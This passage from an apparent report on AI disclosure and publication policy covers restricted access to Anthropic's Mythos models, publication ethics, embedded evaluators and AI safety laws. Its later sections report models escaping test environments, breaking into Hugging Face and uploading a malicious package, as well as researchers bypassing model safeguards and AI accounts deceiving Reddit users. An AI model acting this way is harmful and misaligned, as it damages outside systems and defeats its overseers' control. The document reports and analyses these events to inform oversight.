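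Anthropic has tried to deal with this by vetting users. In August it added Mythos 5 to its security product, and on 6 October it opened three levels of access to applicants. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, explains how they differ:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software. Individual researchers can apply.
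- **Red Team Access** also covers authorised attempts to break into systems. Only organisations can apply.
- **Specialized Access** has the fewest restrictions on use and the strictest checks. Glasswing members moved to this level.

All participants must let Anthropic keep data on their use. This makes misuse easier to investigate, though it may deter companies that don't want anyone else to have a record of their weaknesses. OpenAI has a similar system for vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

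### What the two delays achieved

Anthropic had much better evidence for withholding its model than OpenAI had for withholding GPT-2. Anthropic had working exploits for real software, maintainers had confirmed and fixed some of the flaws, and outsiders later tested the model. OpenAI could show that GPT-2 wrote convincing text, but it could only forecast the harm, and most of the partner studies came after the decision. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, as writing that people can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right.

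Mythos Preview was also much harder to copy than GPT-2. Two Brown students reproduced GPT-2 within months, and by 2024 training a similar model cost about $20. Only a few companies were in a position to build something like Mythos Preview in April 2026. Even so, its lead was short. In September, about five months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest danger rating for hacking in OpenAI's framework. The Brown students had taken at least six months to publish their copy of GPT-2. But OpenAI kept control of Astra and could block its users, whereas anyone could download the students' model and use it however they liked.

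The delay in fully releasing GPT-2 led to useful research on persuasion and detection, and led several other developers to be cautious. There is no good evidence that it prevented any harm. OpenAI's partners could have done much of the same research after a full release, although their results would have come too late to affect the release decision.

Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders about two months to fix flaws before the public could use a similar model, which had safeguards. Maintainers had fixed only a small share of the reported flaws by then, but later attackers can't use the ones they fixed. This makes the benefit easier to see than with GPT-2, where the concern was that readers would believe fake articles, which no software patch could prevent.

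### Power in the hands of chosen companies

A developer that restricts a model decides who can benefit from it. Most of Glasswing's launch partners make or maintain technology that many others rely on, so starting with them made sense. The case for JPMorganChase is weaker, because a bank's repairs to its own systems mainly protect the bank and its customers. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access may have given them an advantage over competitors. The Korean post also says that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some vetted American organisations before October.

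The same problem affects research. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) supports giving academics structured access to companies' models but warns that it could entrench inequalities between researchers.

Shevlane accepts that structured access can concentrate power, but doubts that open release would spread it evenly. Someone who downloads a model can use it but has no say over how others do. Powerful people may also gain the most from a tool available to everyone. For instance, employers can use AI to monitor staff who have no way to monitor them in return. Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies should set the rules for access.

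This is a good argument against assuming that open release is democratic, but it doesn't justify letting a company choose who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed giving that decision to a neutral "staged release board." Such a board could also reassure testers that they would not lose access for reporting something unflattering. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing, but in October people still had to apply to Anthropic.

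### Leaks and competitors

In April, a small group from a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public*. The Next Web wrote in June that Anthropic had not publicly explained the incident in detail. The report describes people using the model, which is less serious than stealing it, because Anthropic can close an account but can't recall a stolen copy.

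Closing the account, though, does not stop an intruder from exploiting a flaw they have already used the model to find. The risk of intrusion also grows with the number of participating organisations. If each one independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Anthropic's identity and security checks should reduce the risk, but adding smaller organisations, which most need help, may increase it.

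Competitors can also make a restriction pointless. The Next Web mentions Buzz, an Israeli startup that says six engineers took three weeks to build a tool that exploits known flaws with a 98% success rate. The company's figure covers only known flaws, and exploiting those is easier than finding new ones. Still, Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, which is why it presented Glasswing as a head start. Competition makes a long delay less valuable and makes it more urgent for defenders to use the time they have.

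A developer that releases its model for download can't use structured access in the same way. Shevlane discusses the alternative of training the model so that it never learns the dangerous skill. For hacking, this might mean leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. The model would probably still learn some of the skill, since Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning.

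People who download the model may also be able to train it on the material the developer filtered out, and the developer could not see them do it. Researchers have proposed ways to prevent this, such as building a model that stops working properly if anyone changes its parameters. But Shevlane calls it "an uphill struggle" to control a model that runs on somebody else's computer. Filtering may still be worthwhile if the developer is going to release the model anyway, since it could make some attacks harder, but it is a weak substitute for keeping control of a model that can do serious damage.

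## Who decides, and whether conduct matches the stated reasons

Several groups often hold the same dangerous information, and any one of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes harmful publication surprisingly likely, even when every group cares only about the common good.

### The unilateralist's curse

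Suppose ten groups find the same weakness, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group decides separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. Because one publication is enough to make the weakness public, the outcome depends on the group that most underestimates the danger. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes.

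Bostrom and colleagues named the problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overvalued the item. In their model, each group's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, each group has about a 16% chance of thinking publication worthwhile. With four groups, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%. Groups are equally likely to underestimate the value, but a group that holds back doesn't prevent publication if another goes ahead.

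The 65% figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. AI researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so their mistakes probably overlap. If all ten groups always made the same mistakes, the chance of publication would be 10%. The real figure is probably in between.

A group can correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking what it would believe if it knew all the others had decided against publishing. In one version of the model, a group acting alone should publish whenever it expects any benefit, but when there are four groups, each should publish only if its estimate of the benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero.

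The groups could also vote. If all ten accepted the result, a harmful publication would need at least six of them to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.015% if their errors are independent. But to hold the vote, they would have to tell each other about the weakness, which is already a disclosure. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a group instead imagine how the vote would go and abide by that. They also recommend deferring to existing laws and customs where these would solve the problem. National rules may only move the problem from groups to countries, since the most permissive country then decides for the rest.

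"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers a slogan for accepting a group decision one disagrees with: "comply in action, defy in thought". Connor Leahy did something close to this in 2019, when he withheld his copy of GPT-2 although he still believed most of his arguments for releasing it.

The same arithmetic makes useful papers more likely to be blocked when several people each have a veto. If a beneficial paper needs the approval of ten reviewers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it. If only one body has a veto, the chance falls to 10%. But nobody can overrule that body, and if it has something to lose from publication, its mistakes won't be random. A company that reviews its own employees' research is in this position. A government agency may be too, if companies feel unable to refuse a request like the one the NSA reportedly made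 about cryptography research.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the majority could silence whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, and that people may remember lone dissenters who were right better than those who were wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, is more hostile, noting that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

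Ellsberg's colleagues worked for the government that the Pentagon Papers embarrassed, so their agreement was weak evidence that secrecy served the public. If ten unconnected laboratories agreed that research on a dangerous virus should stay secret, their agreement would be much better evidence.

### Recommendations and rules for researchers

Shared rules for AI research are fairly new. Partnership on AI, in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), made six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

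1. Researchers should report what their work adds and why they did it, what its consequences might be, and how much computing it used.
2. They should also make discussion of consequences a normal part of research.
3. Research leaders should review possible consequences early, starting when somebody first proposes a project.
4. They should praise people who identify harmful consequences.
5. Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers check whether authors have engaged seriously with the consequences of their work.
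6. They should set up a separate process to decide whether a paper is too risky to publish.

The fourth recommendation addresses a real obstacle, because a researcher who admits that a method is dangerous may lose funding, have the paper rejected, or see a rival publish first while reviewers deliberate. Keeping the last two recommendations separate should also help, because ordinary reviewers then judge only how well the paper discusses the risk.

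Partnership on AI wants researchers to discuss risks in proportion to the size of their contribution. Researchers who make a small improvement to face recognition could cite an existing analysis of surveillance and concentrate on what their improvement adds. Reporting the amount of computing used to train a model also helps with security, because readers can use it to gauge what an attacker would need to train a similar one.

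The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), which advised Partnership on AI, also proposed a record of papers that reviewers rejected because of the risks the papers posed. Without one, nobody can tell whether a conference blocks one paper in ten years or fifty a year. The record could give totals rather than titles to avoid guiding attackers. The institute feared that statements about a paper's impact could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research.

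Security conferences have since turned some of this advice into rules. *Recognition Without Mitigation* compares the 2026 requirements of six conferences (Happe and Cito, 2026).

| Conference | Required of every paper | Conditional or encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Ethics section, analysis of who is affected, weighing of benefits and harms, mitigations | Dual use, ethics board review, coordinated disclosure |
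| IEEE S&P | Ethics section | Weighing of benefits and harms, mitigations, ethics board review, coordinated disclosure |
| IEEE EuroS&P | Weighing of benefits and harms | None |
| ACM CCS | None | All of the USENIX items |
| NDSS | Weighing of benefits and harms | Ethics section, mitigations, ethics board review, coordinated disclosure |
| ACM AsiaCCS | None | None |

All six conferences may reject a paper on ethical grounds, including AsiaCCS, whose guidance is only a sentence or two long. USENIX has the most demanding rules, requiring authors to state why they decided to proceed and to list any risks they have not reduced. None of the six requires every paper to discuss misuse.

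A conference can't prevent publication, because authors can post a rejected paper online. Its rules therefore bind only people who want its approval, but that includes many researchers, since their jobs and grants depend on formal publication.

### An audit of papers on AI hacking agents

Happe and Cito then checked how researchers had dealt with these questions before most of the rules applied. They collected 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution was an AI agent that tries to break into computer systems. They found 35 through a database search and the other 19 by following citations to two early papers, one of which was their own.

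Happe and Cito derived eleven points from the conference rules and the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research. Happe scored each paper on these points and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models scored the same papers as a check, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

| What the paper reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for the experiment, such as an isolated test network | 49 | 91% |
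| Recognition of dual use | 31 | 57% |
| Release of code, or offensive prompts in the text | 27 | 50% |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harms and a decision to proceed | 4 | 7% |

Happe and Cito counted three things as concrete countermeasures: reporting a flaw or safeguard bypass to whoever could fix it, restricting access to the tool, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. The share of papers with countermeasures rises to about a third if general security advice also counts. But among the 31 papers that recognised dual use, 15 had no countermeasure of any kind.

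Thirty-nine papers justified the work on the grounds that skilled security testers are scarce or that more people should be able to test their own systems. Only 8 cited preparing defenders. The first reason is respectable, but criminals can also use a tool that replaces a scarce expert.

Nine papers described getting around a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's provider. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see such bypasses as routine. The habit goes back to both early papers they started from, including their own. Three other papers described warning a provider about dangerous abilities, so the researchers evidently knew whom to contact.

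Papers that released code or prompts recognised dual use more often than the rest (70% compared with 44%). They also offered countermeasures or general advice more often, although the numbers are small. Some authors may have discussed misuse because they knew they were giving readers a working tool.

The audit measures what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. A team could have emailed a provider about a bypass and left that out of the paper to save space. Another 23 papers did not mention whether the code was available, and some of those authors may have kept it private for safety. Happe and Cito therefore describe an omission as a gap in reporting, not misconduct. A paper can also overstate its authors' caution, for instance by promising restricted access when anyone who asks can get it without real vetting.

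Even by Happe and Cito's most generous count, 96% of the papers recognised the danger of misuse, while 70% did something about it. For that count, they treated every unreleased tool as a deliberate precaution, accepted general security advice as a response, and assumed that anyone who protected the laboratory had recognised the danger. The conference rules may not narrow this gap much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing harms. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask specifically about release conditions and help for defenders.

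### The Zurich persuasion experiment

A 2025 dispute concerned both how research was conducted and the danger of its results. Researchers at the University of Zurich had used AI accounts to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum whose members invite others to change their minds. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers did not tell its members about the experiment. Some accounts posed as people such as a rape survivor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used a model to guess a member's age, sex and politics from past posts.

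The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards and told members in April 2025. They asked the university to prevent publication because they thought publishing would encourage others to experiment on people without consent. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using posts from the same forum without deceiving anyone there.

The university had formally warned the lead researcher, but it initially replied that the risks had been small and that suppressing the findings would be out of proportion to their importance. The researchers said they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such systems could be. After Reddit threatened legal action, they decided not to publish.

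The draft reported that the AI comments were three to six times as successful as human ones at changing people's minds. Withholding the paper could not undo the deception, and because the figure had already appeared in the news, the main effect was to stop other scientists from checking it.

The moderators were still right to worry about incentives, because researchers hope to publish their experiments. An independent group could perhaps have reviewed the data and published its verdict without crediting the original researchers. That would have preserved the warning without rewarding the researchers for how they obtained it.

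### Disputes inside companies

Researchers at AI companies usually need their employer's permission to publish. Some companies have a formal review, but Partnership on AI noted in 2021 that they rarely reveal the details. Outsiders mostly learn about these reviews when an employee objects.

The best-known dispute began at Google in late 2020. Managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, to withdraw the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* or remove the names of its Google authors. The paper discussed the risks of large language models, including the energy they use and the biases they pick up from huge collections of text. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google told her it was accepting her resignation, though she says it fired her.

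Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that the paper had overlooked recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He added that the authors had submitted it only a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Colleagues answered that reviewers often approved papers at short notice.

The paper came out in March 2021, so anyone can judge Google's objections. Dean may have been right that it left out relevant research, but authors can fix that by adding a few paragraphs. The paper contains nothing that would help an attacker.

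Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had also introduced an extra review for sensitive topics. It described a manager who asked researchers to "strike a positive tone" in another paper but added that this did not mean hiding real challenges. Softening a paper is harder for outsiders to detect than withholding it, because the published version doesn't show what an earlier draft said.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former researchers said the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and had blocked a paper that compared Google's Gemini model unfavorably with its rivals. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it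 blocked papers about security flaws and said it published them after giving the affected companies time to fix the flaws.

In December 2025, Wired reported a similar dispute at OpenAI. Its sources said the company had become reluctant to publish economic research with unwelcome conclusions, such as job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left in September, wrote in a parting message that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research and that the team's work helped people understand the benefits of AI and the disruption it could cause. In an internal memo, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the company should discuss hard subjects but also had a responsibility to build solutions.

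The 2025 reports rely largely on unnamed employees, and outsiders can't read the blocked work. Both companies have also published plenty of unflattering work, including DeepMind's long studies of social risks. Still, none of the companies argued in these disputes that the withheld research would help criminals, the usual safety reason for secrecy.

### When the risk is commercial

"Publication risk" can refer to several kinds of harm. Suppose a company's researchers find that its chatbot gives worse medical advice than a competitor's. Publishing the result might drive away customers, bring lawsuits, or reveal how the company trains its models, but it would give a criminal almost nothing useful. A manager could truthfully call the paper risky for any of these reasons, though the public would bear little of the risk.

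Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

Commercial and safety reasons for withholding research can be hard to separate. A company that publishes a training method may lose money if the method helps a rival catch up, but publishing may also speed up a race in which companies have less time for safety work. The company can sincerely believe the safety argument while benefiting commercially from secrecy. Outsiders can check whether it publishes flattering test results in detail but withholds unflattering results from the same tests, a difference that danger to the public can't explain.

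Readers also have more reason to be suspicious of a redaction when it removes a conclusion as well as a method. In the chatbot example, the company could publish the finding without saying how it trained the model.

### Outside assessors

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. This partly separates deciding what to conclude from deciding what evidence to publish. Both had pledged to work with outside evaluators under an agreement with the White House, separate from any legal requirements.

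Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic has no veto over the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

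OpenAI followed in November, announcing four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI). They are METR; Apollo Research, which is studying whether models covertly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, which analyses how models work internally. The terms vary by agreement.

| | METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
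|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may have removed | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | None stated | No claims based on talks with employees unless OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
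| What the assessor may disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions or refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

A company can remove much of the evidence from an outside assessment even without a veto over its conclusions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

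The reason for the redactions could be commercial, safety-related or both. The redactions matter more because, as METR acknowledged, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't choose between interpretations of evidence they haven't seen, so they have to rely on METR's judgement.

However, Anthropic did not prevent disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is some evidence that Anthropic wanted more than praise, since a company that wanted only praise would have had a reason to cut that statement.

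For a March review, METR (2026) saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 and described what the public version left out. The companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which private information METR could disclose.

OpenAI's arrangements have drawn more criticism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments,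 that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

Under the rule about conversations, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for a week, Apollo can't publish that on the engineer's word alone. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, do let it report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from office rumours, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish the claims that are easiest to deny.

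Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the deal. Apollo has already used that right. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the restrictions might leave the team unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. Readers who later see an inconclusive result will know one possible reason for it.

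OpenAI can also delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles include time to fix findings before they become public. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, as it does in ordinary software. It makes less sense for a finding about OpenAI's past conduct, such as a safety test that staff skipped, because no fix would make that finding safer to publish.

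Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that auditing can do much yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to test, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Financial auditors can apply rules shared across their profession, whereas METR and Apollo are still working out what to measure. Other researchers can help improve those methods only if they see enough of the evidence.

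Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can compare the full report with the public one and question any redaction that seems designed to avoid embarrassment. Transluce can also bring it disputes that OpenAI's executives have not resolved. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own foundation, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing anything it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

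## What laws require developers to publish, and how regulators respond

OpenAI voluntarily published its analysis of GPT-2 in 2019. California now requires the largest developers to publish some of what they know about their models' dangers, and New York will require this too from January 2027. The European Union relies more on confidential reports to its regulator.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, builds on voluntary practice. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, but that some developers' reporting was too patchy to protect the public, so it made a minimum level of disclosure compulsory.

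### What each law requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved, which it can do in a system card. Giving a model only to selected partners for their own use counts as a release, so the duty still applies to a restricted launch like that of Mythos Preview.

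The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The model must be likely enough to contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Bias, emotional dependence and most fraud fall outside the definition, so developers can still say nothing about most of the harms that ethical analyses cover. As in the availability argument, the definition also excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

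Some reports go only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Nobody can obtain these reports through a public records request.

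New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar to California's law. The amendment in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copied much of California's wording, including the revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York is stricter in a few ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can consider adding publication duties by regulation.

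Under the EU AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of the content they used for training (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). They must also keep technical documentation that the regulator can request. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

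A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not (Euronews, 2026). Signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each of the most powerful models. They promise to publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
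|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force; the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Public | Framework; summaries of risk assessments at release | The same | Summary of training content; under the Code, sometimes summaries of the framework and model report |
| Authority only | Incidents; risks from internal use | The same | Technical documentation, full framework and model report, incidents |
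| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of yearly sales |

The maximum European fine for a company with $50 billion in yearly sales would be $1.5 billion. California's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a small company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but can't be fined under that clause for failing to report them.

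### Safety, security and trade secrets

Both state laws let developers redact what is necessary to protect public safety, national security, their own cybersecurity or their trade secrets, or to comply with other laws. The European Code lets signatories remove sensitive commercial information and details whose publication would weaken their safety or security measures.

Public safety justifies withholding the questions and answers from a biological weapons test, since the people at risk are outsiders with no say in the decision. Cybersecurity justifies hiding how a company stores its models or which attacks get past its monitoring. That protects the company first, but also anyone a thief could harm with a stolen model. This reason may no longer apply once the company has fixed the weakness. A trade secret, such as a training method, can be harmless to the public and still valuable to the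 company for decades.

The state laws nevertheless list these grounds for redaction together. A developer can redact text without advance approval, but has to show that the redaction is necessary to protect a trade secret. It doesn't have to show that the secret matters more than the public's interest in reading the redacted text.

The main safeguard is that the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing it. It must also keep the full text for five years. This is close to what Navaie recommends, and it should let readers tell whether information was removed because it was commercially sensitive or because it was dangerous.

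Developers could easily get around this, though. The laws require only summaries of risk assessments, and leaving something out of a summary is arguably not a redaction. A company could therefore omit an awkward result without marking the omission. What the summary did include would still have to be accurate, because both laws also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

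### What the public would learn about a biological danger

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue finds that its new model can guide biology students through a difficult step in making a dangerous pathogen. The model is large enough to be covered by all three laws, and the New York law has taken effect.

The developer first has to decide whether this is a catastrophic risk. It might argue that the exclusion applies because the underlying facts are already in textbooks. But if the model helps by diagnosing the students' mistakes, that help probably isn't available "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere, so the exclusion wouldn't apply.

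| What the developer does | Public in California and New York | Public in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model for internal use | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Releases the model with safeguards | A summary of the assessment and its results | Perhaps a summary, if the developer signed the Code |
| Learns of the danger only after release | Probably nothing new until the next model or major update | Perhaps a revised summary, if the developer signed the Code |

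In the first case, the state offices would hear about the danger if the developer counted it among the risks of internal use. In the second, a reader in California might learn that the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological risk, that an outside laboratory had tested it, and that the company had added filters. The developer could withhold the pathogen, the step and the test questions. System cards already contain about this much, so the law would mainly affect companies that publish less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

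The AI Office would receive a much fuller account from a signatory, and could ask any other provider for one. The Commission can also evaluate the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, rules in force since August cover how providers must give access, how the Commission chooses independent experts and how it protects confidential information. European officials could therefore know more than American officials, even if the public learned less in Europe than in the United States.

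The state laws are weakest in the third case, because a danger discovered after release is not a critical safety incident unless it leads to serious harm. The developer writes its own framework, so it can choose whether to promise an earlier announcement. If it does, breaking that promise would be a violation.

### Congress and the espionage report

In November 2025, Anthropic published its report on the Chinese espionage campaign without a comparable legal duty to do so. About two weeks later, the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Dario Amodei to testify. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified before two of the committee's subcommittees on 17 December. The hearing also covered quantum computing and cloud services, and it was not an investigation of Anthropic.

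This is how disclosure is supposed to make developers accountable. Anthropic disclosed something that legislators could not have discovered, and they could then question the company in public. But a hearing doesn't oblige a company to hand over the records behind its report, so the members could press Graham on Anthropic's account but not check it. House members and financial supervisors used the Mythos Preview disclosures similarly, to press for wider sharing or access.

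### The test incidents of 2026

The European response to other disclosures was less friendly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), OpenAI also told the AI Office.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. It had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave Claude access to the real internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

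Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth incident while gathering material for METR, which it had engaged to investigate independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it called the incidents closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude seemed to have believed its targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had been reckless. Anthropic attributed the first account partly to wanting to disclose quickly. When an incident is over, a quick report that is partly wrong still seems better than a complete one two months later, provided the company corrects it as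 openly as Anthropic did. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could examine the model's reasoning.

SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report any of this. A critical safety incident generally has to involve death, injury or the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer can also qualify, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The law therefore covers a billion-dollar cyberattack but can miss a model breaking into several companies by mistake, even though such break-ins may be a good warning of a larger attack.

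Both companies had volunteered documents, but the European Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models that escape control.

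The timing of the requests is slightly unclear, and there may have been two rounds. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reported at the start of September that requests had already gone to more than 30 providers, but according to later reports, the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic went out in October.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found that either company broke the law, and it is doubtful whether the law applies at all.

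### Whether the research exemption applies

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu combines this exclusion with the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" and concludes that the Act leaves a structural gap for unreleased models. Lawyers who take this view think the incidents fall outside the Commission's authority because they all happened during testing.

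Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases to the public. Bloomberg's sources suggested another option, treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Bastians and Herbosch think the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

When a developer's duty to assess a model's risks begins may depend on whether it planned to release the model. Three of the four models involved in Anthropic's incidents were versions of models it later released, so the Commission could argue that Anthropic's duty to assess their risks began before release. According to OpenAI's report, which Andrš quotes, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. The case against OpenAI is harder to make if it never meant to offer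 that model to anyone.

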